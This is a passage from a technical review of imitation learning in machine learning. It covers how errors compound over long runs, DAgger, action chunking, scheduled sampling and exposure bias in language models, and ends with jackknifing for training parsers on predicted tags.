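In two other tasks, the learner did worse as T grew. The effect was clear for a small language model that had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, and slight for a car dodging obstacles. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the tasks themselves. Longer bracket sequences are harder to complete, so the learner needs a more complex class of models, and log M increases with T. As evidence, they show that the expert network's weights grew with T, a lot for the brackets and a little for the car. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the theory, and it suggests that using the same model at every step only helps if longer runs don't require a bigger model.

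### One model or many

If each step has its own model with M options, there are M^T possible combinations, and the logarithm of that is T·log M. The bound picks up another factor of T. Leaving out constants, the extra cost after n demonstrations is:

| | One model for all steps | A separate model for each step |
|---|---|---|
| A whole run costs at most R | R·log M / n | T·R·log M / n |
| Each step can cost up to 1 | T·log M / n | T²·log M / n |

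A shared model learns from all nT recorded actions, while each separate model learns from only n of them, one per demonstration, and has its own chance of error.

This explains how the older theory could be right about the benefits of interaction. With separate models, a version of DAgger replaces R by u, the cost of recovering from one wrong action, so the bottom right entry falls from T² to uT. With a shared model, which practically all applied work on imitation learning uses, there is no such improvement in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which u is 1, and prove that every method, interactive or not, has an extra cost of at least order T/n.

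The table can also be applied to pipelines, though this is an inference from the theorem, not a claim by Foster and colleagues. Separately trained stages belong in the right-hand column. If each stage learns only from gold inputs, the worst case is T², which forward training reduces to uT. A loop belongs in the left-hand column, where training on correct inputs may already be about as good as any alternative. The theoretical case for training on predicted inputs is therefore strongest for chains, which are also where it is easiest to do.

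This argument is limited because it requires every stage to be capable of learning its job perfectly from gold inputs, and because T² is only 9 in a three-stage pipeline. Using one model at every stage also doesn't necessarily count as sharing. If the stages do unrelated jobs, the model needs more capacity for each added stage, much as it did for longer bracket sequences.

Experts that act at random are harder to copy. The extra loss can be as high as T·√(log M / n) when each step can add a loss of up to 1. Because the error falls only with the square root of n, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can grow with T², even for a shared model. Interaction does not remove this growth in general. The growth is milder if no single action changes the total loss much, and it disappears if the whole run gets one score between 0 and 1, as a generated text might.

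Foster and colleagues also found a case where interaction with the expert works better than behaviour cloning for reasons unrelated to run length. The expert's first action is random in a complicated way that takes a great many demonstrations to imitate, but any first action is easy to correct at the second step. Behaviour cloning has to learn how the expert chooses the first action, while DAgger can get that action wrong and learn the correction. The researchers call the example somewhat contrived, but it resembles the common situation in which the learner cannot fully copy the expert.

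### Models that cannot copy the expert

*Misspecification* means that no model in the trainable class can reproduce the expert exactly. This can happen when a robot has fewer sensors than the person who demonstrated the task, or when a small language model learns from a large one. The forest-flying aircraft was one example, because its policy had no memory.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how close training gets to the best model available. If that model has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.001 from the expert, log-loss training may return a model whose squared distance is larger by a factor of order T, even with unlimited data. For T = 500, the squared distance would be of order 0.5, and the learner would be wrong in a large share of its runs.

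A made-up comparison shows how this can happen. Model A copies the expert perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000 and is wrong at every step of the remaining one. Model B is wrong at 0.09% of steps, scattered at random. B scores better on any objective that adds up errors over steps, because A is wrong at 0.1% of steps. But if each run has 500 steps, B makes a mistake in about 36% of runs and A in 0.1%. The sum doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed across runs.

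DAgger's objective is also a sum over steps and has the same limitation. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective of this kind, including those used in interactive imitation learning, can be off by a factor of order T. The ordinary logarithmic loss can do worse, because it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a single recorded action. They describe a smoothed version that keeps the factor close to T, but it requires access to the expert's action probabilities.

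The demonstrations contain enough information to do better. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator gets within a constant factor of the best model, whatever the value of T, but it requires optimisation that is impractical at scale. Rohatgi and colleagues also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor even for a simple family of sequence models. With only two possible tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor of T by any chosen constant, but its computing time rises with the constant.

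How bad this is depends on how the model falls short. Foster and colleagues show that the error from log-loss training does not grow with T if some model is close to the expert by a stricter measure, one that heavily penalises giving too little probability to the expert's actions.

These are worst cases, and interaction can help a great deal in practice. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 270-million-parameter language model to solve school maths problems, with a 1-billion-parameter model as its teacher. The student is so much smaller that it very likely cannot match its teacher exactly. Every method in which the teacher scored the student's own attempts did substantially better than cloning the teacher's solutions. This is consistent with Rohatgi and colleagues' proof that interactive objectives can fail, which doesn't rule out their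 doing better than cloning in other cases. The experiment didn't vary the length of the solutions, so it doesn't show whether errors grew with T.

Misspecification can't fully explain such results. Sriraman and colleagues point out that interactive training also tends to do better when student and teacher have the same architecture. They propose that the teacher's own mistakes are the cause.

### A teacher that slips

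In this model, the teacher takes the expert's action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise samples an action from a noise distribution. The learner has to match the expert *without* the noise. If it only had to match the noisy teacher, the earlier guarantee would still apply.

For a deterministic expert, cloning the noisy demonstrations, with a correction for the noise, gives a squared Hellinger distance from the noiseless expert of at most order

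(1 − η)^(−(T+2)) · log(M/δ) / n

The first factor grows exponentially with T. At η = 1% and T = 100 it is about 2.8, but at η = 10% it is about 46,000. It becomes large when η is well above 1/T, so that a typical demonstration contains several slips. Even this formula assumes the learner knows the exact noise level and distribution.

Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method restricted to such demonstrations can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case. Their example is a corridor of T rooms. In each room one action leads onward, and the others lead to a dead end for the rest of the run. Two candidate experts agree in every room except the last, and the learner has to find out which one is the real expert. When the teacher slips before the last room, it ends up in the dead end, and the demonstration contains nothing that could tell the candidates apart. It reaches the last room with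 probability (1 − η)^(T−1). For η = 10%:

| Rooms | Demonstrations that reach the last room |
|---|---|
| 10 | 39% |
| 50 | 1 in 175 |
| 100 | 1 in 34,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 1.3 billion |

Because the candidates agree on how to reach the last room, an interactive learner can walk there itself and ask the teacher what to do. In the example, the teacher answers correctly 95% of the time, so a handful of questions is enough to identify the right candidate. As in DAgger, the teacher's answers don't move the learner, so a mistake by the teacher spoils only one label instead of everything that follows, as it would in a demonstration.

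In general, Sriraman and colleagues' interactive algorithm needs on the order of T²·log M / (ε²(1 − η)²) rounds, where ε is now the learner's target squared distance. If the expert is deterministic and the noise is limited and well spread over the possible actions, another version needs a number of rounds that doesn't grow with the length of the run, and it doesn't require knowing the noise in advance.

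They tested the idea on a task of adding 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing down each running total. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after one wrong total, all later totals were random. By a rough calculation, only about 3 in 1,000 demonstrations were free of errors. Cloning learned nothing, while the new interactive method reached perfect accuracy. Surprisingly, standard on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores the student's own output token by token, also learned nothing. It samples the student's tokens at random, so the student makes mistakes, after which the teacher's scores are useless, whereas the new method always continues with the student's most probable token. With a noiseless teacher, cloning learned fastest.

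This noise is deliberately harsh. Real teachers sometimes notice a mistake and recover, and demonstrations of recovery are useful training data.

### Steering angles instead of buttons

The favorable results so far all require the learner to pick exactly the expert's action in most runs, so they don't apply to continuous actions such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can get within about 1/n of a smooth function after n examples and still never hit its exact value on a new input. The chance of a disagreement, p, is then 1, so the bound R·p is useless.

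Even tiny errors can grow exponentially. For example, a system's deviation from the intended path might be x at one step and either 1.05x + u or −1.05x + u at the next, where u is the learner's control. The learner can't tell which from the demonstrations, because the expert never leaves the path. Near the path, any smooth policy behaves roughly like u = kx for some number k, so each step multiplies the deviation by 1.05 + k in one system and by k − 1.05 in the other. Whatever k is, at least one of these factors has a magnitude of 1.05 or more. At a factor of 1.05, a deviation grows about 130-fold in 100 steps and about 17,000-fold in 200.

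This toy system is unstable, but Simchowitz and colleagues' main theorem covers much better-behaved systems, in which deviations fade quickly both when the controls stay at zero and when the expert is in charge. They construct problems of this kind where the learner's error in use is at least of order 1.05^T times the error achievable on expert data, up to a ceiling. In the earlier bound e_k ≤ ε_k + L_k·e_(k−1), this corresponds to an L below 1 when the expert controls the system and above 1 when the learner does. Leaving the controls at zero would be safe, but a smooth policy cannot do that in situations the demonstrations miss and also imitate the expert well in the situations they cover.

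In simulations of such a system, the learner's runs got worse during training while its error on held-out expert data fell. Random controls did better than every learned policy.

The theorem applies to policies that are smooth, have no memory and use at most a fixed amount of random noise. If the system itself may be unstable, the growth can reach 2^T, and no method that learns only from the expert's runs can prevent it. Both results are about specially constructed systems. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, the learner showed no growth over 500 steps.

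One way to keep errors from compounding is *action chunking*, a common practice in robotics. The policy observes the situation once, predicts a sequence of several actions and carries them all out before observing again. Observing less often helps here because errors grow through the learner's reactions to its own deviations, and it doesn't react during a chunk. If each reaction can magnify a deviation fivefold and the system shrinks it by 20% per step when left alone, then eight steps are enough to bring the deviation below its original size, since 5 × 0.8⁸ is about 0.84.

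*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that with long enough chunks of actions, the model's error in deployment is at most a constant times its error on expert data, however long the run. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. Predicting several actions but executing only the first does not help. In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks drastically raised the success rate.

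Chunking relies on the system being stable by itself. A robot arm that receives target positions is often stable, because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling it towards the target. For unstable systems, the demonstrations have to change. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the expert's situations are spread out enough around the path, ordinary cloning works and its error grows at most linearly in T. The learner then sees how the expert responds to small deviations in every direction, which clean demonstrations don't show.

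Zhang and colleagues get this spread by adding random noise to the expert's actions as the system executes them, while recording the action the expert intended. Some demonstrations must be free of noise, because the noise also shifts the average path. The data is collected once, before training, and nobody has to label the learner's own runs. On a simulated humanoid, this worked more reliably than DAgger, which suffered from the poor runs of its early policies.

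### Paying for single labels

Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations when they conclude that interaction doesn't help a shared model. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels instead. Their version of DAgger runs the current policy, asks the expert to label one randomly chosen situation from the run, and updates the policy. After N labels, the performance gap between the policy and the expert is of order u·T·log M / N.

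For the same N labels, behaviour cloning gets N/T demonstrations, and its guarantee is R·T·log M / N. The interactive guarantee is better by a factor of R/u. If an interactive label costs C times as much as one recorded step of a demonstration, interaction is still better when C is well below R/u. Suppose the loss over a kart lap can reach R = 1,000, and one mistake adds u = 10 with the driver back in control. An interactive label is then worth tens of recorded steps, probably because successive images from one lap are nearly the same, so a thousand of them provide much less information than a thousand images from different laps.

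The interactive method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels on several of four simulated control tasks with 1,000-step runs. The gains were larger on the harder tasks. Labelling single situations also means the expert doesn't have to steer a kart that doesn't respond, but a person may find it hard to judge a situation from one frame.

The table below sets out how errors grow under each condition and what interaction adds.

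| Condition | Growth with T, from expert data alone | Does interaction help? |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all steps, able to copy a deterministic expert | Extra cost grows as T | Not in general per demonstration; yes per label if mistakes are cheap to correct |
| A separate model for each step | Extra cost grows as T² | Yes, it grows as uT |
| Expert that acts at random, one model | Demonstrations needed can grow as T² | Not in general |
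| No model can copy the expert | Distance can be T times the best model's, or worse | Not in the worst case for step-by-step losses; often in practice |
| Noisy teacher, noiseless target | Demonstrations needed can grow as (1 − η)^(−T) | Yes, rounds needed grow as T² at most |
| Continuous actions, stable system | Error can grow as 1.05^T for simple policies; no growth with long enough chunks | Not needed with chunking |
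| Continuous actions, unstable system | Error can grow as 2^T for any method | It can, but disturbed demonstrations also work |

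## Scheduled sampling in text generation

A text generator trained on reference sentences usually lacks the expert that DAgger needs. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed a simple workaround in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. During training, the model receives some of its own words as input in place of the correct ones, but it still learns to predict the reference's next word. The method helped the team win an image-captioning challenge that year. Its main weakness is that the reference's next word may no longer fit the words before it.

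### The algorithm

The models were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. For each word of a reference sentence, training goes as follows.

1. Flip a coin that comes up heads with probability β.
2. On heads, feed the network the correct previous word. On tails, feed it the word it predicted for that position itself, either its most probable word or a random draw from its predictions.
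3. Either way, train the network to give the reference's next word a high probability.

With β = 1 this is teacher forcing, and with β = 0 the network sees only its own words, as it does in use. Bengio and colleagues start near 1, because an untrained network produces random words, and lower β as training goes on. They suggest three schedules, where i counts the training batches so far and k and c are constants:

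- **Linear:** β = max(β_min, k − c·i)
- **Exponential:** β = kⁱ, with k below 1
- **Inverse sigmoid:** β = k / (k + exp(i/k)), with k at least 1

The inverse sigmoid stays high at first and then drops quickly. With k = 1,000, β is about 0.87 after 5,000 batches and 0.04 after 10,000.

### Captions, parse trees and speech

The captioning network trained on 75,000 images with five human captions each. BLEU-4 and CIDEr measure how closely a caption's wording matches the human captions.

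| Previous word during training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Scheduled sampling with random words instead of the model's | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Always the model's own | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Random words gave about a fifth of the BLEU gain and half of the CIDEr gain, so part of the benefit came simply from disturbing the input, whether or not the changes resembled the model's mistakes.

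In the second task, a network turned a sentence into its grammatical tree, written as a sequence of symbols. Scheduled sampling raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 86.5 to 88.1. With only 40,000 training sentences, the network also overfitted, and Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether scheduled sampling had reduced the overfitting or the mismatch. A network trained only on symbols it had generated itself often produced invalid trees.

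The third task was to label each short slice, or frame, of a speech recording with a sound category. Recordings averaged 304 frames, and the network read its previous label along with the sound. The error rates fill all four cells of the four-way test:

| | Correct previous labels in testing | Own previous labels in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct labels | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| Trained on its own labels | 34.6% | 35.8% |

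The difference in the right-hand column suggests about 10 percentage points of mismatch error. This figure is rough because each network reads its own labels when run in a loop, so the two were tested on different inputs. The left-hand column also comes from a different set of recordings. The best scheduled version, in which β fell from 0.25 to 0, reached 34.5%.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that the cause is that the same label usually covers several frames in a row. A network that always sees the correct previous label can therefore do well by copying it and making little use of the sound. In use, it copies its own mistakes, like the classifier in Kääriäinen's example. The network trained on its own labels learned to rely on the sound instead.

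### Line by line against DAgger

Hal Daumé, who had co-developed SEARN, compared the two methods in a blog post, *a dagger by any other name* (2016).

| | DAgger | Scheduled sampling |
|---|---|---|
| First round | Usually the expert's demonstrations | Close to teacher forcing |
| Each decision | The expert's with probability β, otherwise the learner's | The reference's word with probability β, otherwise the model's |
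| Label | What the expert would do in the situation reached | The word at the same position in the reference |
| Data | Keeps the examples from every round | Uses each batch once, then generates new ones |
| Training | Retrains on all the data | Makes one small update per batch |

Daumé does not consider the last two rows an important difference, since DAgger can also run with small updates. He describes scheduled sampling as DAgger applied to neural networks with new schedules, and criticises the paper for not testing whether those schedules are better. DAgger's guarantee requires the expert's share of decisions to fall toward zero, and a linear schedule with a minimum above zero does not meet this condition.

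The major difference is the label. In Daumé's example, the reference is "The little bird flew into the mailbox" and the model has written "The bird". The best next word is "flew", but scheduled sampling uses the third word of the reference, "bird", as the label, so the model learns to write "The bird bird".

This cannot happen in the speech task because, as in handwriting recognition, the correct labels don't depend on earlier predictions. The dataset can therefore supply the expert's labels, which makes scheduled sampling close to real DAgger. This may be why training entirely on the network's own output worked for speech but failed for captions and trees. Bengio and colleagues instead say it failed for captions because the task is hard to learn when the network is fed only its own words.

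### A language with two symbols

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that unlimited data would not solve this problem. His proof uses sequences of two symbols. In a simple case, the first symbol is a fair coin flip, H or T, and the second always copies it, so the language contains only HH and TT.

Teacher forcing learns this exactly, because an H is always followed by an H. We now set β to 0.5 and consider 100 training cases in which the network sees H as the first symbol.

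- In about 50 of them, H is the true first symbol, so the target is H.
- In the other 50, the network produced the H itself. The training example is equally likely to be HH or TT, so the target is H in about 25 cases and T in about 25.

The target is H 75 times and T 25 times. The logarithmic loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these frequencies, so the best-fitting network copies with probability 0.75. In general, this probability is β + (1 − β)/2. At β = 0 it is 0.5, and the network generates HT and TH as often as HH and TT.

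Huszár's general formula shows the same effect. Let P be the true distribution and Q the model's, and let KL(P‖Q) measure how badly Q fits P, with 0 for a perfect fit. Scheduled sampling then minimises

KL(P(x₁)‖Q(x₁)) + β · E_P[KL(P(x₂|x₁)‖Q(x₂|x₁))] + (1 − β) · E_Q[KL(P(x₂)‖Q(x₂|x₁))]

E_P averages over true first symbols, and E_Q averages over first symbols generated by the model. The last term compares the model's prediction with P(x₂), the overall frequency of each second symbol, because the model's input there is not the first symbol that preceded the target. That term is smallest when the model ignores x₁. Huszár concludes that, in longer sequences, scheduled sampling pushes a network towards learning which words are common at each position and ignoring the words before them.

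A DAgger-style expert would give H as the target whenever the network generated an H, so the network would learn to copy at any value of β. The harm therefore comes from the targets rather than from training on inputs the network generated.

Huszár suspects that the method won a competition despite its flawed optimum because training stopped before the network reached it. The input may also have helped. If a sentence nearly determines its grammatical tree, the network's own symbols are usually correct and the targets still fit. The parser's perplexity, roughly the number of options it chose between at each step, was only 1.1, compared with 7 for captions.

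*Professor Forcing* (2016) accepts Huszár's objection but notes that scheduled sampling improves results on some tasks. It replaces scheduled sampling with an adversarial method, which requires training a second network, a discriminator, alongside the generator.

### Repairing the targets

*Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2017) gives an example in which the reference is "The cat purrs" and the model writes "The dog barks". Scheduled sampling then trains the model to write "purrs" after "dog". The real mistake was "dog", but the error at the third word cannot correct it. The model chooses the top-scoring word, and a tiny change in its parameters usually leaves that choice the same, so the error at the third word gives no signal about which way to adjust the parameters to avoid "dog".

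Goyal and colleagues replace the choice of a single word with a weighted average. Each word y has a score s(y), and the next step receives the average of all the words' numerical representations, weighted in proportion to exp(α·s(y)). If "dog" scores 2.0 and "cat" 1.9, and the other words' weights are negligible, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48 at α = 1, and 0.73 and 0.27 at α = 10. With a large α, the average is close to the representation of the highest-scoring word, but it still changes smoothly with the scores, so training can use the error at "purrs" to raise the score of "cat".

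On German–English translation, teacher forcing scored 19.1 BLEU, ordinary scheduled sampling up to 19.9, and the best smooth version 20.6. On finding names in German text, the F1 scores were 53.3, 54.8 and 56.3, in the same order. Training the smooth version only on the model's own output worked for names, where each label belongs to a fixed input word, but was unstable for translation. Goyal and colleagues attribute this difference to the far larger number of possible translations, but it is also consistent with the explanation that the method works when targets stay correct.

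The smooth version still uses "purrs" as the target after "dog". Xu, Niu and Carpuat (2019), in *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation*, tried to fix the targets themselves. Their model writes a whole translation of its own, and each reference word may then match any position in it. The probability of the reference word y_t is

Σ_j a_tj · p(y_t | the model's own words before position j)

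The weights a_tj add up to 1 and are largest where the model's internal state is most similar to y_t. If the reference is "We ate dinner yesterday" and the model begins with "Yesterday", the word "dinner" can match a later position without penalty. Xu and colleagues add this objective to ordinary teacher forcing. The BLEU scores, averaged over five runs, were:

| Training | German–English | English–German | Vietnamese–English |
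|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 27.4 | 22.6 | 23.6 |
| Scheduled sampling, β decreasing | 27.5 | 22.6 | 24.0 |
| Smooth scheduled sampling, β decreasing | 27.3 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Scheduled sampling, β fixed at 0.5 | 22.9 | 17.8 | 19.6 |
| Flexible word order | 27.9 | 23.3 | 24.6 |

Scheduled sampling barely improved on teacher forcing here, and the smooth version did no better, contrary to Goyal and colleagues' findings. Fixing β at 0.5 made results at least four points worse, as expected from Huszár's argument. The decreasing schedule may have avoided this because β started at 0.91 and took more than 20 checkpoints to fall to 0.5, so a model selected early would have trained mostly on correct words.

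Flexible word order allows words to move but doesn't supply new ones, so a sentence about a dog must still include "purrs". A complete fix would compute the best next word for whatever the model has written. A researcher commenting on Daumé's post had tried this by choosing the continuation with the highest BLEU score. The sentences were often ungrammatical, and common words such as "the" often became targets because they were likely to match something. Xu and colleagues describe a similar attempt that worked well only when the model's words were already close to the reference.

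Scheduled sampling also slows training more for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, than for recurrent networks. Recurrent networks process words in order anyway, so it added no noticeable training time. Transformers can process all the words of a training sentence at once under teacher forcing. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) explains that the original algorithm cannot do this, because each sampled word depends on the words sampled before it, and proposes a parallel version.

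Teacher forcing remains the standard way to pretrain large language models, usually without scheduled sampling. Later training often uses the model's own outputs, but the training target is a reward or a teacher model's scores rather than the next word of a reference text. Weather forecasting uses related schedules.

### Does exposure bias matter much?

If exposure bias were severe, models trained with teacher forcing should have generated text poorly. Researchers have disagreed about how large the bias is, partly because they measured different things.

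Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, applied the theory of behaviour cloning directly. Their learner was GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and their expert was a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia articles. The learner received the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and continued the text up to a length of 512 tokens. The loss at each step is log(o/p) averaged over the tokens the expert might choose, where o is the expert's probability for the next token and p is the learner's.

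Let ε be the average loss per step on real text. Without compounding, the total loss over l steps of the learner's own text would be lε. The *excess error* is the percentage by which the actual total exceeds this. It depended heavily on how the learner picked its tokens:

| Choice of next token | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search (keeps the five best partial texts) | 70% | 81% |
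| Random, using the model's probabilities | 39% | 19% |
| Random, with flatter probabilities | 25% | 16% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

When it always chose the most probable token, GPT-2 repeated one sentence about the breaking of a blockade over and over.

Arora and colleagues describe total error as growing near-quadratically and the excess as growing near-linearly. These descriptions agree because an excess of cl gives a total of lε(1 + cl), which contains a quadratic term, although c is small. The quadratic bound allows a total of up to 500 times lε after 500 steps, but the measured totals were about 1.2 to 1.7 times lε.

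Perplexity, the standard test of a language model, did not reflect this accumulation because it measures predictions on real text. This is equivalent to testing a driving policy on held-out demonstrations. The logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per step on real text but only 0.40 with the average error on the model's own text.

One weakness of this design is that the expert was also trained with teacher forcing, so its predictions of what should come next may be unreliable too when GPT-2 writes the same sentence ten times.

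In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues compared how well a model continued real text and text it had generated itself. A transformer trained on Wikipedia articles received a 20-word prompt, then a passage of 20 to 60 words that was either real or generated by the model, and wrote 20 more words. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have written much better after real text, and the difference should have grown with the length of the passage.

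Continuing from real text instead of the model's own improved several automatic measures of quality and diversity by about 1% or less, and the advantage did not grow much with length. On a scale of 0 to 5, human raters scored the quality of the continuations at 3.61 after 60 words of real text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's own. The scores for consistency with the preceding text were 3.93 and 3.80, but this measure puts continuations of flawed text at a disadvantage.

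These scores don't measure whether each next word has the right probability, which requires knowing the true distribution. He et al. therefore used text from a large trained model in place of real text and trained a smaller model on it. The smaller model's predictions were 0 to 3% further from the large model's when continuing its own text than when continuing the large model's text. Shuffling the words of the large model's text raised the distance by almost 90%, so the measure can detect a serious mismatch.

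The model also recovered from bad input, and its writing improved as it continued from a shuffled passage. He et al. suggest that this self-recovery keeps errors from accumulating. They acknowledge that their measures are only proxies and do not capture overall quality, since a model that ignored all earlier words would show no exposure bias.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. He and colleagues mostly drew words at random and looked at short passages. With random choice, Arora and colleagues found an excess of 39%, apparently over texts of up to 512 tokens. If the excess grows in proportion to length, it would be around 5% at 60 tokens, which would be hard to notice in human ratings. The large effects appear in long texts and when the model always picks its most probable words. Changing how the model picks words reduces these effects without retraining.

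Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, questions whether exposure bias is a separate problem. Training on correct preceding words fits the probability of the whole sequence and so maximises the likelihood of the data, as in Foster and colleagues' analysis. Schmidt argues that what people call exposure bias is poor generalisation to new sentences, and that the proposed remedies work as regularisation, which limits overfitting.

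Schmidt tested this on a million sentences from books, and measured how improbable a model found each sentence (lower is better):

| Share of correct words in training | Training sentences | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47.86 | 52.66 |
| 99% | 48.11 | 52.60 |
| 95% | 48.38 | 52.69 |
| 90% | 49.02 | 52.89 |

With a very small amount of sampling, the model fits the training data less well and new sentences slightly better, as it would with mild regularisation. Larger amounts harm performance, which also agrees with Huszár. But this test, like perplexity, gives the model the correct preceding words, so it cannot show whether sampling made the model better at continuing its own text.

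Huszár offers another explanation for unnatural text. Maximum-likelihood training heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to anything in the data, so a model too simple to fit all the data spreads its probability widely and sometimes writes things no person would. This can happen even when every preceding word is correct.

### Translation: later words and unfamiliar subjects

Translation systems that write from left to right usually do worse in the second half of a sentence. In *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) found that accumulating errors are only part of the explanation. They also trained systems that write from right to left. If accumulation were the main cause, these systems would do worse in the left half, which they write last.

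In German–English translation, both systems did better on the left half of the sentence. The left-to-right system scored 10.2 BLEU on the left half and 8.4 on the right, and the right-to-left system scored 9.4 and 7.8. In translation into Japanese, both systems did better on the right half. Wu, Tan and colleagues attribute this to sentence structure. English tends to put the main subject first and details later, while Japanese does the reverse, and the parts with more regular wording are easier to predict.

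They then isolated the effect of earlier errors by feeding the systems the correct preceding words during testing. For English–Chinese, this raised the left-to-right system's score by 1.7 points in the first half of each sentence and 2.6 in the second. The right-to-left system also gained more in the half it wrote last, so errors do accumulate. These gains probably overstate the damage, because the correct preceding words also show how the reference phrased the sentence, which makes the reference easier to match.

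The effect is larger on unfamiliar subjects. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained a German–English system on medical texts and tested it on law, computing, the Koran and film subtitles. The system often produced fluent English unrelated to the source, such as translating "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it."

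They compared teacher forcing with *minimum risk training*, in which the model writes several translations of a sentence and learns to favour those that score well against the reference. This method has no misaligned next-word targets because it scores whole sentences.

| | Teacher forcing | With minimum risk training added |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, medical texts | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| BLEU, other subjects | 11.2 | 12.0 |
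| Unrelated translations, other subjects | 33% | 26% |

On medical texts, only 1 to 2% of the translations from the model trained with teacher forcing were unrelated to the source, so a test on medical texts alone would have shown no benefit.

To see why the model produces translations unrelated to the source, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability that the teacher-forced model gave to each word of the correct translations and of random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar subjects, the model gave the correct translation a higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so once the model had begun an unrelated sentence, the source did little to correct it. Minimum risk training widened the difference throughout the sentence. Because it also changes the training objective, the comparison doesn't isolate exposure bias, but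 the word-by-word probabilities support Wang and Sennrich's explanation.

### A failure that teacher forcing itself causes

All these measurements concern models that take their own output as input. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the usual argument about compounding assumes the model predicts the next word accurately when the preceding words are correct. Such a model has learned the task and makes mistakes only when carrying it out, so a program that checks its output and backtracks could still get the right answer from it. They show that teacher forcing can also prevent a model from learning the task.

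Their example is a star-shaped graph, with several paths leading out from a central node. The model receives the central node, a goal node at the end of one path, and a shuffled list of the graph's connections. It has to write out the path from the central node to the goal. The path is easy to find backwards, because only one route leads from the goal to the central node.

Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each later one. It can predict every node after the first by looking up the previous node in the list and copying its neighbour, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. Only the first step out of the centre requires finding the right path. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing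 more about planning from the later nodes, and the first node alone provides too little signal for it to learn to plan.

In use, the model picks a path at random and follows it perfectly. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested two versions of GPT-2 and one model with a different architecture, Mamba, and that none of the three beat chance, even with two paths of five nodes.

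The model's first prediction is no better than a guess even though all its inputs are correct, so the failure does not come from compounding. It can look like compounding because one wrong node at the start makes the whole answer wrong. In the four-way test, the error would already appear in the cell for training and testing on gold inputs. Backtracking would only let the model guess again.

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects the two failures. A model that hasn't learned the crucial early word will probably get it wrong when generating text, and then has to continue from its own mistake. Exposure bias can therefore make the output worse without being the original cause of the error.

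Bachmann and Nagarajan remove the shortcut by hiding the answer during training and making the model predict all the answer's words at once. This solved the task in some settings, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task* notes that it did not work consistently.

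## Parsers and document readers trained on machine-produced inputs

In a chain of models, the correct answers for a later stage don't depend on the upstream model's output, so developers can train the later stage on that output without the misaligned targets of scheduled sampling. This is difficult when the upstream model has learned from the same training data, as it often has.

### A tagger on its own training text

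A *part-of-speech tagger* labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. A *dependency parser* uses the words and their tags to predict which word each one depends on. In "The dog barks", for example, "dog" depends on "barks". Both models usually learn from a *treebank*, a collection of sentences that people have annotated by hand with tags and dependencies.

As early as 1994, *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* recommended training parsers on automatically tagged text, although training on gold (human-assigned) tags is the simplest approach. Some taggers had error rates below 3%, but their errors were systematic, and a parser in use never gets its tags from a person.

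A tagger makes unusually few errors on the treebank it was trained on, because it has already seen the correct tags. If a parser is then trained on the tagger's output for that same treebank, it sees fewer wrong tags than it will in use. Suppose the tagger gets 1% of tags wrong on its training text and 6% on new text (invented figures). About one in five 20-word sentences would then contain a wrong tag in training, compared with about seven in ten in use. The parser learns that tags are almost always right, and relies on them even when the words suggest a different analysis. A tagger that had memorised the treebank would reproduce the gold tags exactly, so training the parser on its output would be the same as training on gold tags.

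The standard remedy is *jackknifing*:

1. Split the treebank into n equal parts, called folds.
2. Train a tagger on all the folds except one, and use it to tag the one left out.
3. Repeat this until every fold has predicted tags.
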